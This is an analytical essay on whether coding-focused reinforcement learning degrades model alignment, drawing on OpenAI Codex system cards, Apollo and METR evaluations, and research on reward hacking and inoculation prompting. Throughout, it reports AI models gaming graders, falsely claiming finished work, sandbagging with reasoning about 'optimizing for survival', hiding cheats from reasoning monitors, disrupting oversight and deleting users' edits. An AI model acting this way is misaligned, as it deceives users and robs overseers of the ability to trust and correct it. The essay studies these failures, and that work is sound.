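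The refusals were fragile. When the researchers got a model to search before it could refuse, for example by telling it to begin with "I need to search for more information," safety fell much further in the trained models than in the originals. The trained models' query safety was up to 68.6% lower than the originals' for Qwen and 69.6% lower for Llama. On the money laundering request, the original Qwen made one safe search and stopped, while the trained one made three harmful searches, each for a different step of the crime.

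Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the reward favors queries that closely match the question, whereas safe behavior requires changing a harmful question into something else. In support, they found that as training went on, the activations at the start of a query moved steadily along a direction associated with harmful searches, ending about 2.5 times as far along it as in the original models. Penalizing that movement during training restored the original level of safety, at least against the same trigger, with little loss of accuracy.

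The researchers leave open whether the effect extends to running code. It might, because a coding agent normally starts a task by opening files or running commands, often before it has written anything like a refusal, so the trigger in the search study may be close to its everyday routine. But commands such as listing a directory don't copy the user's request as a search query does. The models were also fairly small, and the researchers ran each of their 16 training configurations only once.

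### The published refusal scores of two Codex models

For commercial models, the closest thing to an experiment is a developer's own comparison of a coding variant with its base release. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) compares codex-1 with o3 on how often each avoided unsafe content in 13 categories. codex-1 scored lower than o3 in six categories and the same in the other seven.

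| Category | codex-1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data, semi-restricted | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Hate | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Personal data, restricted | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Sexual exploitation | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.98 | 0.99 |

o3 had a perfect score in 11 of the 13 categories, so codex-1 could only tie or lose in those. Its six losses and no wins therefore can't be judged by assuming that each model was equally likely to come out ahead, which would put the probability of that result at about 3%. The sizes of the gaps are more informative, but a test would need roughly 190 prompts per model to reliably detect a drop from 1.00 to 0.96, and OpenAI doesn't say how many it used. On StrongReject, which tests resistance to prompts designed to get around refusals, codex-1 was marginally better, at 0.98 against 0.97.

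OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) compares GPT-5-Codex with gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, on harder conversations modeled on real use. GPT-5-Codex scored higher in seven of 11 categories and lower in the other four. OpenAI attributes the lower scores to "natural noise in the evaluation" but gives no sample sizes or error bars.

A standard calculation shows what it would take to check this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

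n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts. For threatening harassment, with scores of 0.719 and 0.755, this is 7.84 × 0.387 / 0.0013, or about 2,340. Replacing 7.84 with 1.96² gives the number of prompts above which the gap that OpenAI actually observed would count as significant.

| Category | GPT-5-Codex | gpt-5-thinking | Prompts per model for 80% power | Observed gap is significant above |
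|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening harassment | 0.719 | 0.755 | 2,340 | 1,150 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.919 | 0.955 | 710 | 350 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.945 | 0.958 | 4,280 | 2,100 |
| Extremism | 0.946 | 0.954 | 11,600 | 5,700 |

So noise is a plausible explanation if OpenAI used a few hundred prompts per category. If it used 1,000, the drop in the self-harm category would be hard to dismiss, though one significant result in 11 comparisons wouldn't be very surprising even if the models were identical. The calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent. If both models answered the same prompts and tended to fail on the same ones, the drop would be hard to dismiss even with fewer prompts. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the counts.

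However, if the harassment test is too small to show that GPT-5-Codex got worse, it is also too small to rule that out. OpenAI is less cautious about favorable differences. It says in the same paragraph that GPT-5-Codex outperforms o3 on all the baseline safety tests, but in its own table GPT-5-Codex scores 0.945 for sexual content involving minors and o3 scores 0.957.

GPT-5-Codex showed no general decline across the 11 categories, and its largest change was an improvement, from 0.790 to 0.858 on nonviolent illicit requests. This is mildly reassuring about the finished product, but it is weaker evidence about coding training, because OpenAI also gave both Codex models extra safety training, including training to refuse malware requests. That safety training could have repaired any harm from the coding stage before the tests.

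### Honesty and sabotage

Even a large and precise refusal test would not cover most of alignment. When a coding agent falsely reports success or quietly disables a safety check, the user's request is usually harmless, so the agent has no reason to refuse it.

codex-1 is a good example. Before OpenAI trained it specifically to admit failure, it correctly said that it couldn't complete a task in only 15% of a set of synthetic cases. Refusal scores would not have revealed this. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which tests honesty in software work directly, models actively deceived in 63.1% of cases. The rate fell to 17.7% when the instructions told them to be honest and allowed them to refuse unreasonable requests, so an honesty score depends heavily on what the prompt permits.

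Refusal scores can also miss harmful actions when the request itself is harmful. The Llama model that Yang and colleagues trained scored 97.1 for refusal without any trigger, yet with web search it issued harmful queries in 57.1% of cases. A tester who read only its replies would have missed those queries.

Reinforcement learning may also change how a model reasons about being tested. OpenAI found that o3 paid increasing attention to graders in alignment tests, capability tests and games, even though it rarely cheated successfully in training. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, OpenAI also saw an increase when it gave more capabilities training to models that had already had safety training, which is roughly how a developer makes a coding variant. OpenAI did not study that case in depth, and *models may behave differently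 in graded episodes* disputes its reading of some of the transcripts. If OpenAI is right, a coding variant could match its base release on a refusal test partly because it has become better at recognizing such tests.

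## Training measures against cheating and its spread

Developers can try to keep a model from cheating during coding training, or to keep the cheating from changing the rest of its behavior. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. Yudelson and Ivanov's models cheated freely but otherwise behaved much as before, while OpenAI's copy of GPT-4o cheated only occasionally and still removed oversight far more often than its honest counterpart.

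### How Xiaomi kept cheating down in a large run

*MiMo-V2.6* describes the first kind of effort in unusual detail. Xiaomi trained two models, the larger with about a trillion parameters, and coding made up 68% of the reinforcement learning tasks. In early experiments, the models often repaired a project by finding the fix that its maintainers had already published. When asked to fix a bug in pytest, a testing tool, one model installed a newer release and read the corrected source. On other tasks, the models downloaded a single repaired file, copied the whole current project, or followed a bug report to the change that had closed it. They did this openly, and in one case a model wrote "Let me look for the fix" before listing the versions it could download.

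Xiaomi turned these cases into training examples and added them during mid-training, a stage before reinforcement learning. In each example, the model reflects on its faulty reasoning, rewrites the step where it went wrong and continues from the task description alone. Xiaomi found that the examples improved alignment but gave no separate figure for their effect.

The Xiaomi team then removed build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches that could reveal the answer from the tasks, along with all project history after the starting commit. It also cut the sandboxes off from the network. The Qwen team had kept network access because its models needed to install packages, but Xiaomi left the necessary packages in the sandbox.

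Next, Xiaomi had a "hack agent" try to cheat on the cleaned tasks. It found many ways to cheat that nobody had seen in training, and fixing those exposed others, so Xiaomi repeated the process until the agent could no longer cheat on any task. During training, the team audited rollouts for new forms of cheating, and a grading model set the reward of any confirmed cheat to zero.

Confirmed cheats stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout training for both models. Each step had 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each, or 25,088 rollouts, so 2% would be about 500 cheats per step. These would receive no reward, but the 2% figure excludes any cheats that the grader missed. It also doesn't show which measures kept the rate low.

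The low rate also partly reflects a lack of opportunity. A model that can't reach the published fix is never rewarded for taking it, but it also doesn't learn to avoid taking it when it can. Programmers' own machines usually have network access, and a single command can install newer releases of most packages. The 2% figure is therefore good evidence that training rewarded few cheats of the known kinds, but much weaker evidence about what the released models do in a customer's repository.

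### Stricter graders and the cheats they miss

A stricter grader can improve code quality as well as reduce cheating. For most coding tasks, Xiaomi's grading model compared all the rollouts of a task and moved reward from poor passing solutions to better ones. In a comparison using the smaller model, training without this grader produced code that increasingly hid errors, relaxed validation and changed configuration to suit the evaluation. Training with the grader produced smaller changes that stayed within the request. Grading took 12.7% of the larger model's $2.6 million reinforcement learning budget, or about $330,000, which seems modest.

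However, a grader can penalize only the cheats it recognizes, and catching some of them means the others are reinforced more strongly. Suppose three of eight rollouts cheat and five fail honestly. If the grader misses all three cheats, each has a group-relative advantage of +1.29. If it catches two and sets their rewards to zero, the remaining cheat's advantage rises to +2.65. Xiaomi's version of the formula doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage rises less, from 0.625 to 0.875. Cheating gets less total reinforcement than before, but all of it goes to the kind the grader misses.

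Baum (2026) analyzes the same incentive in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*. Training favors a violation whenever it earns more reward on average, after penalties, than obeying the rules. On a task that a model solves honestly 5% of the time, a cheat that passes whenever it goes uncaught earns more on average than honest work unless the grader catches over 95% of cheats. Few graders are likely to be that reliable on the hardest tasks. Baum adds that more training can make a model better at evading the monitor, so a detection rate measured early in a run may not last.

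One alternative is to let the model learn the cheat and then remove what it learned. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) confine the updates from detected cheats to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. This can also remove cheats that the monitor never detected, perhaps because they depend on the same learned tendency as the detected ones. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors, so it is too early to know whether the method would work in a run like Xiaomi's.

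### Permission to cheat

Some cheats will probably get through, so developers also need to limit what else the model learns from them. Inoculation prompting does this by changing the instructions the model sees in training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding "hard-code the solution to pass the tests" to a coding prompt. The model then practices cheating as something the user asked for rather than as disobedience. The developer removes the instruction after training.

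Telling a model not to cheat can make matters worse. In Anthropic's study of its production coding environments, strict prompts against hacking made models more likely to sabotage and lie, The Decoder reported. A model that earns reward by breaking an explicit rule is practicing rule-breaking as well as cheating. However, Yudelson and Ivanov saw no such effect when they forbade cheating partway through training.

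The best 2026 evidence that permitting cheating during reinforcement learning limits the misalignment it causes comes from Jose and Stastny. In some runs, they told Llama 3.3 70B that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores ended up very close to those of models that had never learned to. However, the headline scores overstate how much misalignment there was to prevent. If the scenario in which the model can disrupt monitoring is excluded, cheating without permission raised the average score only from 0.265 to 0.298.

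Jose and Stastny report that inoculation had no measurable benefit for Golechha and colleagues' Olmo and GPT-OSS models. Misalignment in those models was low and uneven to begin with, so a benefit would have been hard to detect. Anthropic has used inoculation in training its commercial models.

There are two explanations of why inoculation works, with different implications for a released model. One is that the model treats cheating as allowed, so cheating doesn't teach it that it is a bad assistant. The other is that the model ties its bad behavior to the unusual prompt, and behaves well later only because that prompt is gone. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes inoculation in roughly the second way, as moving the triggers for harmful behavior outside the prompts that the model normally sees.

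In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found strong support for the second explanation, at least when models learn by imitation. They trained models with inoculation prompts on three kinds of bad data, including insecure code and obvious lies. The models behaved well on standard questions, but the misalignment returned when they were given the inoculation prompt, harmless prompts with a similar form, or even prompts with the opposite meaning. If the inoculation prompt had worked simply by giving permission, a prompt that withdrew permission should not have made the models misbehave.

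They also revisited the original emergent misalignment paper's comparison run, in which users had a legitimate reason to request insecure code. GPT-4.1 trained on the same data gave substantially misaligned answers when the test questions included a statement that they were for educational purposes. Giving a legitimate reason for the code during training had limited where the misbehavior appeared but had not removed it.

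Misalignment was lower, though not zero, when the models learned from answers they had generated themselves or from examples that included reasoning. Both are normal in commercial reinforcement learning, so the problem may be milder there. Retesting Jose and Stastny's inoculated models with similar wording put back into the prompt would be a good way to check.

### When coding itself is the trigger

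Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained on insecure code diluted with ordinary helpful conversation. They tested the models on the usual questions, with and without an instruction to write the answer as text inside a Python program.

| Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt (mixes of up to 90% insecure code) | Misaligned answers, Python format (20% insecure code) |
|---|---|---|
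| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |

Training on up to 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code did not remove the effect either, which makes OpenAI's repair with a couple of hundred examples less reassuring. The Decoder reported that conversational safety training made Anthropic's cheating model behave well in chat but left it misaligned in programming contexts. Khursheed and colleagues mixed constitution questions into training, which also reduced cheating in conversation but not on coding tasks.

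Misbehavior that appears only when the prompt looks like code might be a minor problem in a general chatbot, but nearly every prompt a coding variant receives looks like code. If its developer uses only conversations to train out the misbehavior and to test for it, the model could get excellent results and still behave badly in most of its actual work.

### Documents in place of a prompt

A prompt must be present throughout the risky training, so it can't help with training that the developer doesn't control. It also has little room to explain a complicated idea. Training the model on documents might avoid both limits. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues had already shown that training a model on documents about its tendency to cheat could either increase or reduce its cheating.

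Jose and Stastny trained Llama on 56,000 documents that present cheating as acceptable, mixed in equal parts with ordinary web text. Claude models wrote the documents, which are set in an invented future where AI developers welcome reward hacking because it reveals flaws they can patch.

The model defended this view in debate, applied it to related tasks, and judged its own cheating more favorably than the original Llama did. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents.

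Part of this gap existed before the model had cheated at all. The documents alone raised its rate of disrupting monitoring from about zero to about 90%. That one scenario is a tenth of the overall score, so it adds about 0.09. The researchers aren't sure why this happened, and note that others have criticized the scenario as unrealistic. Leaving it out gives a fairer picture of what the cheating did:

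| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Llama trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

Cheating therefore raised misalignment about four times as much in the model that approved of it. Some of that increase came from reinforcement learning in general, because the same model reached 0.334 when trained on the problems with the loopholes closed. Cheating itself seems to explain the remaining difference of about 0.10.

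Jose and Stastny trace the link between cheating and bad character to ordinary pretraining. They argue that 200 million tokens of synthetic text are too few to break a link formed over hundreds of billions or more. Llama was easier to influence with their documents about judging actions by their consequences, because it had no strong prior association to override. But they tested only one model, with a small adapter, on one set of problems. Developers train on much larger collections of text about how their models should behave, so a better or larger collection might work.

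Prompt inoculation generally still worked on the document-trained model, although one of the permissive prompts was unreliable. The result is therefore evidence against this way of implanting a belief more than against inoculation itself. It also means that a model's stated opinion of cheating is poor evidence of how further training will affect the model.

Xiaomi's mid-training examples demonstrate corrected behavior instead of arguing for an opinion, but they also come before reinforcement learning. According to Jose and Stastny, OpenAI researchers found that the benefits of alignment mid-training often did not last through later training, so the improvement Xiaomi saw may have faded by the end of the run.

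### Penalizing what the model writes

Many coding models announce their cheats in their reasoning, as MiMo did, so it is tempting to penalize them for it. Google did this by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when a penalty for taking shortcuts affected the model's written reasoning:

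- language associated with cheating fell by 61%;
- features of the solutions associated with cheating rose by 26%;
- the share of cheats that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The problem was getting worse, though anyone tracking only the model's words would have concluded that it was more than half solved. If the number of cheats rose by the same 26% as the features of the solutions, there were 126 cheats at the end for every 100 at the start. The unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46, while the openly mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to about 80.

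The cause is the same as with a grader that misses some cheats. If two rollouts use the same trick and only one explains it, the penalty gives that one the lower score, so training reinforces using the trick without mentioning it. In a comparable run where the model's thoughts were hidden from the grading process, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

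The effect may be larger or smaller in other models. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so they could more easily learn to leave things out of it. Google treats the accident as a reason not to penalize its models' reasoning.

Developers can unintentionally pressure a model to hide its cheating. Xiaomi's grading model examines whole rollouts to decide which ones contain cheating. If it can see the reasoning, a model that writes "let me look for the fix" is more likely to lose its reward than one that looks for the fix without comment. Judging only the commands and the finished code would avoid this, but the grader would probably catch fewer cheats.

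### Evidence that would support a claim about a released model

To check whether cleaned tasks and stricter graders worked, a developer would need to test the finished model with the opportunities to cheat restored. It could give the coding variant and its base release new repair tasks with network access and the published fix available, and have people or a different grader look for cheats. If 300 such tasks produced none, the developer could be about 95% confident that the cheating rate in similar conditions was below 1%. A low rate of confirmed cheats during training can't support that conclusion, because it depends on the same grader that shaped the model.

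Even then, a low rate might mean only that the model recognized the test. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate in one environment fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt included a sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 had also misdescribed some of its solutions so convincingly that peralice at first mistook the grader's correct detections for errors. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work, but they are a good reason to check the code itself and to vary how much a task looks like a test.

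Testing the effect of examples added before reinforcement learning requires comparing two copies of the model, one trained with the examples and one without, after both have finished the coding stage. Testing the effect of rewarding good conduct directly, as OpenAI did when it trained Codex models to admit failure and preserve users' edits, requires the same kind of comparison.

An inoculated model has to behave well in coding sessions as well as in conversation, and under prompts that resemble its training prompts, including ones that forbid cheating. Outside testers can't write such prompts without knowing the original wording, so the developer would have to share it.

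A developer that relies on reading the model's reasoning would have to disclose whether anything that affected the reward had access to that reasoning. It would also need to identify cheats from the model's actions and report how many the reasoning left out, both before and after the coding stage. Google would have missed that its accidental penalty had made cheating worse if it had not measured the solutions separately from the reasoning.

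## What OpenAI has disclosed about the alignment of its Codex models

Between May 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI published three short addenda and two full system cards on the safety of its Codex models. All five documents contain refusal scores, but they contain much less about what the models do when a task is going badly and nobody is checking. Some outside results on one model appeared only in the next model's card.

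### codex-1 and false claims of finished work

In early testing, OpenAI found that codex-1 often claimed to have finished tasks that were extremely difficult or impossible, such as changing code that didn't exist. A grader that only runs tests does little to discourage this, because a model that admits failure gets no more reward than one that lies about it.

OpenAI addressed the problem by training the model on tasks that it couldn't do as requested and rewarding honesty about them. It altered real environments and generated synthetic ones. Some lacked a key file, and others had a different repository in the container from the one the request assumed. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI penalized the model for presenting results inconsistent with its actions and rewarded it for correctly acknowledging missing resources, limits of the environment or its own uncertainty.

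On a synthetic set of such cases, the share in which the model correctly said it couldn't complete the task rose from 0.15 to 0.85, the largest improvement in honesty that OpenAI reports for any Codex model. However, the test closely resembles the training. A missing file is easy to notice and mention, but a model may be more likely to falsely claim success after working for hours on a real bug without fixing it. The score also covers only tasks the model should give up on, so it wouldn't show whether the model had learned to give up too easily.

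OpenAI gave no score for o3, the model codex-1 was built on, so it's unclear whether the coding training caused the false claims. The problem may well predate that training, since outside researchers had seen a prerelease version of o3 make false claims about tools it couldn't use. OpenAI also trained codex-1 to cite the terminal logs and files behind its statements, which makes a false report easier to catch if the user checks them.

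The addendum contains no test for scheming or sabotage. OpenAI relied on o3's system card for dangerous capabilities and argued that the extra training hadn't substantially changed what the model could do, citing similar scores on SWE-bench. OpenAI made no comparable argument about how the model tends to behave.

### GPT-5-Codex and the tests of its base release

OpenAI's addendum for GPT-5-Codex covers refusals, jailbreaks, malware, prompt injection and dangerous capabilities. It has no test for deception or scheming, and it doesn't repeat the test of whether the model admits failure, so readers can't tell whether codex-1's improvement lasted when OpenAI switched from building on o3 to building on GPT-5.

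GPT-5 itself had more thorough testing. Apollo Research, which specializes in testing models for deception, examined it before release, as described in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. Apollo measured how often the model took covert actions, which it defines as strategically misrepresenting, omitting or concealing information that users or developers would consider important. Averaged over 24 test environments, GPT-5 took covert actions 2.46% of the time, compared with 5.12% for o3.

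In one environment, the model takes measurements and reports them to an auditor, and honest figures could lead regulators to shut the organization down. GPT-5 reported false values in 3% of runs, once inventing a backup refrigerator and its temperature. When the instructions stressed that nothing mattered except the model's goal, the rate rose to 21%, and GPT-5 usually repeated the lie when the auditor followed up. o3 almost never lied here, although it was about twice as deceptive as GPT-5 overall. A new model can therefore be less honest in a particular situation even if it is more honest on average, which is a good reason not to infer a coding variant's behavior from its base release's average.

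Apollo also tested a helpful-only GPT-5, without the usual safety training. It took covert actions 28.36% of the time overall and falsified measurements in 93% of runs even without the stronger instructions. So GPT-5's honesty depends heavily on post-training, and more post-training could change it.

Impossible Coding Task, the environment that sounds most like a coding variant's work, is also the hardest to interpret. Apollo first recorded covert actions in 57% of GPT-5's runs there, but the figure fell to 2.1% after it adopted a stricter definition of deception. If all 24 environments count equally, this change lowered GPT-5's overall rate by about 2.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the rate that remained. A published deception rate for a coding model could therefore depend mostly on how the tester classifies doubtful reports about failed work.

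Another difficulty is that GPT-5 often reasoned about being evaluated. In 48% of samples it considered how the environment would grade it, and in 14% it reasoned specifically that someone was testing its alignment or honesty. Apollo found no consistent link between this awareness and deception within individual environments, but it couldn't rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than in ordinary use.

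### Two outside evaluations of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) is the first of the five documents to include outside tests for deception. Apollo tested the version OpenAI had fixed for release for deception, scheming and the ability to carry out sabotage. Apollo also repeated the longer tasks with compaction switched on, since compaction lets the model work past the limit of its context window. Performance improved slightly overall but got worse in some settings.

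Apollo found that the model sometimes falsified data, pretended to have completed tasks, broke rules or denied its earlier actions, at rates broadly comparable to GPT-5's. In specific tasks, however, it falsified task completion and sandbagged (deliberately underperformed on a test) more often than GPT-5. Apollo thought this might indicate a greater tendency toward reward hacking.

This is the most direct published sign that a Codex model might have learned bad behavior from its training, and OpenAI had already tried to train codex-1 not to make false claims of completion. But the card doesn't identify these tasks or give rates for them, so the increase could be from 1% to 3% or from 10% to 60%. The card also compares the model with GPT-5, which was not its base release, so any difference could have come from the update to the underlying reasoning model instead of the coding training.

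Apollo concluded that the model was probably not capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. That conclusion depends on the model's limited abilities as well as its tendencies, so it would be weaker for more capable later models.

METR evaluated the same model in November 2025 but stated, "We did not assess the alignment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max." It examined whether further development over the next six months could produce models able to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to survive independently of human control. It left out sabotage inside an AI company, which it had considered for GPT-5, because it had found it hard to decide what such an assessment should cover. OpenAI's summary of METR's work describes the two risks but omits the disclaimer about alignment.

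METR still collected some relevant evidence along the way:

- **Reward hacking:** An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs on software and research tasks as possible cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them, or 3.6%. The monitor had caught 95% of known cheats by other models. METR gives no matching rate for GPT-5, so this can't confirm or refute Apollo's suspicion.
- **Harm under pressure:** METR ran three scenarios ten times each, in which the model could blackmail someone, leak information or let an executive die. It did none of these things. In one run its reasoning considered leaving the executive to die before it decided against it. Zero in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, and GPT-5 had also scored zero.
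- **Sandbagging:** METR checked 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign of deliberate underperformance. The monitor flagged seven, but all turned out to be false alarms.

The last result is compatible with Apollo's finding. METR was mostly looking for sandbagging that would have distorted its capability measurements, while Apollo's finding concerned specific tasks in Apollo's tests. METR also describes its evidence on this as weak.

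METR received an early checkpoint on November 4 and another on November 7. OpenAI told METR on November 11 that the second checkpoint was final, then said on November 12 that a bug might have affected it and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14, ten days after receiving the first checkpoint, and OpenAI published its system card on November 18. Most of the results are from after the bug warning, but 11 of the 81 transcripts came from the early checkpoint.

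METR also relied on statements from OpenAI that it did not verify, including that no training had directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. METR cautions readers against treating the arrangement as robust oversight.

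### Training against overwriting a user's edits

A coding agent can also do serious damage without deceiving anyone. If a user asks it to "clean the folder" or "reset the branch," it may run a command that permanently deletes their work. OpenAI noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt such actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task.

One plausible explanation is that nobody else edits the files in ordinary training environments. A model trained there has little reason to treat an unexpected change as someone's work, and undoing it may help the tests pass. But OpenAI didn't compare Codex models with general ones on this, so it's unclear whether coding training caused the problem.

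For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI added a second model to the training environment to simulate the user. The simulated user made conflicting edits during a rollout, and the coding model received a reward if it didn't revert them. OpenAI also built a test of whether a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. OpenAI used the same training method for GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it also added instructions to the Codex command-line tool so that the model would ask the user about conflicting edits.

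The OpenAI system card for GPT-5.4 later added a harder test. After a long rollout, the model has to undo its own changes while leaving the user's work alone. "Perfect reversion" in the table below measures whether the model undoes its own changes, and a dash means OpenAI gave no score.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Preserves user's work (long tasks) | Perfect reversion (long tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
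| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

The first column shows steady progress, and the failure rate fell by almost two-thirds from GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex. It's less clear how much training with the simulated user contributed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the first model trained this way, scored only five points above GPT-5.1-Codex. OpenAI would have needed about 1,250 trials per model to detect that difference reliably, and it doesn't report how many it ran. The two models may also differ in other ways. OpenAI did report scores from before and after codex-1's honesty training.

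GPT-5.3-Codex had the best score on the original test, but on the harder test it preserved the user's work in only 8% of the long tasks, less than half as often as its predecessor. Anyone who had read only GPT-5.3-Codex's own card would have expected it to be the safest Codex model to leave unsupervised on a shared project.

This is probably a failure of skill more than of intent, though the user loses the work in either case. Even GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had trained for this kind of task, reverted its own changes perfectly in only 18% of cases. This suggests that models lose track of which changes are theirs. Rewarding the earlier models for leaving a user's edits alone doesn't seem to have taught them to distinguish those edits from their own.

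The same card compares how well models ask for confirmation before taking consequential actions on a computer. For both financial transactions and high-stakes messages, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.99 and the general GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 1.00. For other confirmations, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.91 and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.94. These gaps are small and may be noise, which is hard to judge without sample sizes.

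### GPT-5.2-Codex and results that came out later

OpenAI's addendum for GPT-5.2-Codex, published a month after the release of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, returned to a shorter format. It has no section on sandbagging and no results from Apollo or METR. The only outside evaluator was Irregular, a security company that measured the model's hacking ability. The only new evidence on how the model behaves during ordinary coding work is its destructive-action score of 0.76, compared with 0.75 for its predecessor.

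The previous card reported a possible increase in reward hacking. The addendum doesn't mention this finding, although the obvious next step was to check whether the increase had continued in the new model.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, published seven weeks after the release of GPT-5.2-Codex, includes Apollo's test results for the earlier model as a comparison. It reports that GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.66 on tests of sabotage ability and had a low rate of covert action, but it doesn't give that rate, the date of the tests or the checkpoint tested. It's unclear whether OpenAI had the results when it released GPT-5.2-Codex and left them out of that model's card, or whether Apollo tested the model afterward to provide a baseline.

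The coding variant was less capable of sabotage than the general GPT-5.2, which scored 0.75. This is surprising because the tests consist of machine learning engineering, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. These two scores are the only figures on deception or sabotage in the five documents that compare a Codex model with its stated base release. The documents don't compare how often the two models deceive, which would matter more for whether GPT-5.2's alignment evidence applies to the coding variant.

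### Apollo's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI again published a full system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, with a section on Apollo's testing. Apollo tested a "near-final, representative version" this time, so the released model may differ slightly from the one it tested.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1 for sabotage ability in Apollo's tests. That is well above GPT-5.2 (0.75) and GPT-5.2-Codex (0.66), and also above human machine learning experts. In these tests, Apollo explicitly tells the model to compromise another model by fine-tuning it, for example to insert a backdoor, make the other model underperform on purpose, or set up a hidden channel for messages. The score therefore measures ability and isn't evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex wants to sabotage anything.

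The score is also a "best-of-10" average, meaning that it counts the best of ten attempts at each task. This makes a model look more reliable than it is. If every task were equally hard and a model could only pass or fail, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

best-of-10 score = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

where p is the chance of success on a single attempt. A score of 0.88 would then correspond to a success rate of about 19% per attempt, and 0.66 to about 10%. Apollo's real tasks vary in difficulty, so these are only illustrations. A saboteur that needed several attempts would presumably leave more traces, and a user who runs a coding agent on a single task gives it only one.

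The card lists other limits of Apollo's results. The tasks are short and sandboxed, and they don't test whether the model could hide its sabotage, evade detection or succeed against realistic monitoring. Even so, Apollo notes that the improvement may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on a model being unable to do harm. Apollo's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, three months earlier, was partly an argument of this kind. As such arguments weaken, a developer has to depend more on evidence that the model doesn't tend to misbehave.

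The card is much less precise on that question. Apollo found low but nonzero rates of covert action, comparable to those of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. If "comparable" means near GPT-5's 2.46%, the model would act deceptively about once in 40 runs of tests that Apollo designed to elicit deception. The rate in ordinary work could be much lower, but heavy users run thousands of tasks, so they could still encounter some deception.

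GPT-5.3-Codex also sometimes sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, on questions about subjects like biology and chemistry, even when the prompt gave it no goal that this would serve. In some cases it reasoned explicitly about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. The model may only have been repeating a familiar story about AI systems under test, and the card doesn't report how often this happened. Even so, sandbagging is a problem for a developer that uses test scores to decide which safeguards a model needs.

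The practical effect was probably small in biology and chemistry, because OpenAI already treated the model as highly capable there. It matters more for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI used the model's test performance to rule out a High rating. One of those tests had 20 problems, each of which had delayed OpenAI staff by at least a day, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly lower on it than GPT-5.2-Codex. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026) that OpenAI should closely examine the problems that the older model solved and the newer one failed. With so few problems, chance could easily explain the drop, but reading a handful of transcripts would have been a quick way to check, and the card contains no such analysis.

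Apollo also found that about 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens (fragments of text) were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2 called Robin Alpha. The foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English, so a capable monitor could probably still follow the reasoning. They were more common when the reasoning had degenerated into repetitive loops, which would be harder to follow.

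### Unplanned evidence from the hacking tests

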